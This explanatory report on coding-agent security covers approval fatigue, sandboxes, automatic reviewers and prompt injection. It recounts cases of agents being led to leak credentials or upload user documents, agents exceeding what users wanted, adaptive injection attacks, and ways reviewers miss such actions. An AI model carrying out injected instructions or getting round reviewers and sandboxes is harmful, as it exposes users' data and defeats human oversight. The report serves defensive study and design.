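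The agents seem to have treated some of the requirements as features to build. One specification asked for a page that greets visitors by name, with no accounts, but the added paragraph told the agent to hash passwords. In 38 pairs of applications whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, 17 of the applications built without the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 36 of those built with it.

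Andročec argues that the extra warnings don't mean the agents wrote worse code, because the number of packages grew faster than the number of warnings. In the 86 pairs he could compare:

- **Without the paragraph:** 2.19 warnings ÷ 4.49 packages = 0.49 per package.
- **With the paragraph:** 3.93 warnings ÷ 9.87 packages = 0.40 per package.

He is right about the code, but an application's owner has to deal with the total, which rose by 79%. However, a warning only means that a package, or something it depends on, has a known flaw, which an attacker may be unable to reach through the application.

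Three packages brought in all the warnings that appeared only with the paragraph. Twelve applications used only alternatives to such packages and had no high-severity warnings, while the 67 that used at least one such package averaged 5.1 high-severity warnings. Andročec therefore suggests telling the agent which packages to use. The advice still needs testing, because he noticed the pattern after the experiment and Claude Code built 11 of the 12 applications that used only alternatives.

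Scanners also miss many problems. They can't easily detect that one customer can see another's order, so the experiment is weak evidence about broken access control, the most common problem in the audit of 200 applications. Most of the improvement was in basic settings such as security headers, and Andročec did not confirm that attackers could exploit any of the findings. Some of the benefit may also have come from the request being longer and more demanding, rather than from its security content. Claude Code's median time per application rose from 180 to 350 seconds, and Andročec did not test a paragraph of the same length on another subject for comparison.

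### Who has to act

In both experiments, an easy request worked, but a builder has to know to make it. The platform (the company behind the coding agent or vibe-coding service) could make it a secure default by adding the same text to every request.

| Remedy | Who must act | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for production-ready code or list security requirements | Builder | Fewer returning flaws, fewer scanner findings |
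| Include security instructions in the agent's set-up | Platform, or a builder who installs them | Flaws returned less than half as often |
| Prevent the agent from finishing while a risk it has named remains | Platform | Proposed by Deng and colleagues, not tested |
| Name safer packages and check dependencies | Builder or platform | A pattern in 12 applications |
| Train models to act on the risks they recognise | Model maker | Not tested, but greater capability alone helped only up to a point |

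A platform has some reason to hesitate to use Andročec's paragraph, because it slowed generation and added login systems to applications that didn't need them. He recommends matching the requirements to the application. A platform could do this by asking whether the application will have users before adding rules about passwords.

### Approval fatigue

An agent can also do damage while it works, by deleting files or sending data to the wrong place. To guard against this, Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but required the user's approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests, and that approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them, appeared within weeks.

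Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later approval rate of 97% for permission requests. A high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because most are harmless. The company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

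The testers were not risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also used the result to justify a product change. Even so, when 86% of people approve a dangerous command, it makes little sense to blame one person for doing so. Most of them would be excused under the substitution test from just-culture practice.

False alarms in browsers teach people to ignore warnings in much the same way, and figures from OpenAI suggest how rarely an approval request matters. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can use. The other 720 would have interrupted a person, but a second AI agent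 reviewed them instead and rejected seven. If a person spent 30 seconds on each request (an invented figure), then

720 × 30 seconds = 6 hours, or about 51 minutes for each action rejected.

Few people would keep reading carefully for that long, and they may not understand what they read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets any code in the script run. The paper examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative.

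Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make developers check what their agents do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more approval requests, so the survey doesn't show that awareness makes people careless.

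A tool can make fatigue worse by treating repeated approvals as permission for future actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They warn that people who keep approving may be tired rather than expressing a preference. Letting users write their own rules isn't an easy solution either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated agent. Rules that participants wrote stopped less overreach than either having people approve each action or having a model review it.

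Users might pay more attention if they were asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of individual requests, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. The coding agent Devin also asks users to approve a plan, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

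### Sandboxes and automatic review

A sandbox makes many approval requests unnecessary. The first version of Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code let the agent write inside the project folder, blocked network access by default, and cut approval requests by 84%. This figure measures interruptions rather than prevented harm, but the remaining requests are more likely to deserve attention. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends that if too many routine actions need review, the owner should adjust the sandbox before making the reviewer more lenient.

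In August 2026 Anthropic also made an automatic reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and recommends against substituting it for careful human review of high-stakes systems. But a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off, and for the people running them an imperfect reviewer is an improvement.

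An automatic reviewer can fail where a sandbox would work. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, testing the company's defences, tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with an instruction to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a reviewer checking whether the agent was doing what the user asked would have found nothing wrong. A sandbox could have kept the credentials out of reach or blocked the transfer.

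Sandboxes can have gaps too. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had to contact Anthropic's servers. Someone outside the company showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic now blocks requests that use another account's key.

Many builders start from open-source agents, whose safeguards vary. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 popular projects. In 152 of them, an agent could take similar actions by several routes, such as a command line and a plugin. Of those, 93% had some form of approval or authorisation and 70% some form of sandbox, but a safeguard on one route did not always cover the others. Dai and colleagues did not measure how well the safeguards worked.

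### Why no setting removes prompt injection

Requiring a login works because a program can check a password and reject everyone who lacks it. A language model has no equally reliable way to reject a prompt injection, because it receives both its owner's request and an email's contents as text and has to determine what should influence its actions.

Models have become much better at resisting attacks. Anthropic commissioned a test that made ten attempts at each of 72 attack scenarios, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. The true success rate for similar attacks could still be above zero. It could be as high as 4% if all ten attempts at a scenario tend to turn out alike, because the test then provides only 72 independent results.

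The testers had also prepared the attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the new ones, though real attackers can adapt theirs. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, attacked an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their unadapted emails succeeded less than 1% of the time, but the success rate reached 96.7% when the same model played the attacker and revised the emails after each failure. The assistant did not have the protections of auto mode, so these results aren't directly comparable with the testers' results.

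Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose an email asks an agent to pay a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. In one case the approval is real, and in the other an attacker invented it. If the agent sees exactly the same information in both cases, it must act with the same probability, *p*:

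- chance of carrying out the attack = *p*
- chance of blocking the genuine request = 1 − *p*

An agent that pays 90% of such refunds pays 90% of the fraudulent ones and refuses 10% of the genuine ones. These two error rates always add up to 100%, so a stricter setting reduces fraudulent payments only by refusing more genuine refunds.

The proof depends on the agent being unable to tell the cases apart, but an agent could do so by asking its owner, checking a company record or verifying a digital signature. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this, and also that their theorem doesn't show that indistinguishable cases will always exist. They argue that each check covers only some of the claims an attacker could invent, and that indistinguishable cases will become more common as agents work more independently. That prediction is reasonable and suggests that prompt injection will remain a risk,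 but it doesn't prove that every agent will be vulnerable.

Clear limits from the owner still help. In another test, an email thread contained one request the owner had authorised and another, to contact an outsider, that the owner had not. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases. When the owner stated that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for two other models.

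### Restricting what an agent can do

If a model may follow a malicious instruction, a designer can limit what happens next. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs:

- **Action selector.** The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
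- **Plan then execute.** The agent decides which actions to take before it reads anything untrusted.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model with no dangerous tools reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no.
- **Dual model.** One model uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools.
- **Code then execute.** The agent writes a complete program for the task, which then processes the untrusted text.
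- **Context minimisation.** The system removes the user's request from the model's view before the model writes its answer, so hidden instructions in the request can't influence that answer.

Suppose an owner tells an agent to send today's schedule to a manager. With the plan-then-execute design, the agent first commits to two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the manager. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or a recipient, but it can still change what the email says. The design therefore limits the damage without preventing every injection.

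These designs give up some usefulness. An agent with a fixed plan can't act on a new request it finds in an email, even if the request is genuine. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that isolating an agent from outside information this way could make some tasks impossible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the trade-off because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current kinds of language model. Their case is strongest for narrow products, such as a customer-service agent that needs only a few actions.

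A personal assistant like OpenClaw is harder to restrict because people install it to do many things. Its makers could still ship it with permission to read mail and write drafts but not to send anything. A malicious email might then cause the agent to write a bad draft, but the draft would stay in the owner's mailbox until the owner sent it. If the agent writes dozens of drafts a day, though, the owner may start sending them without reading them.
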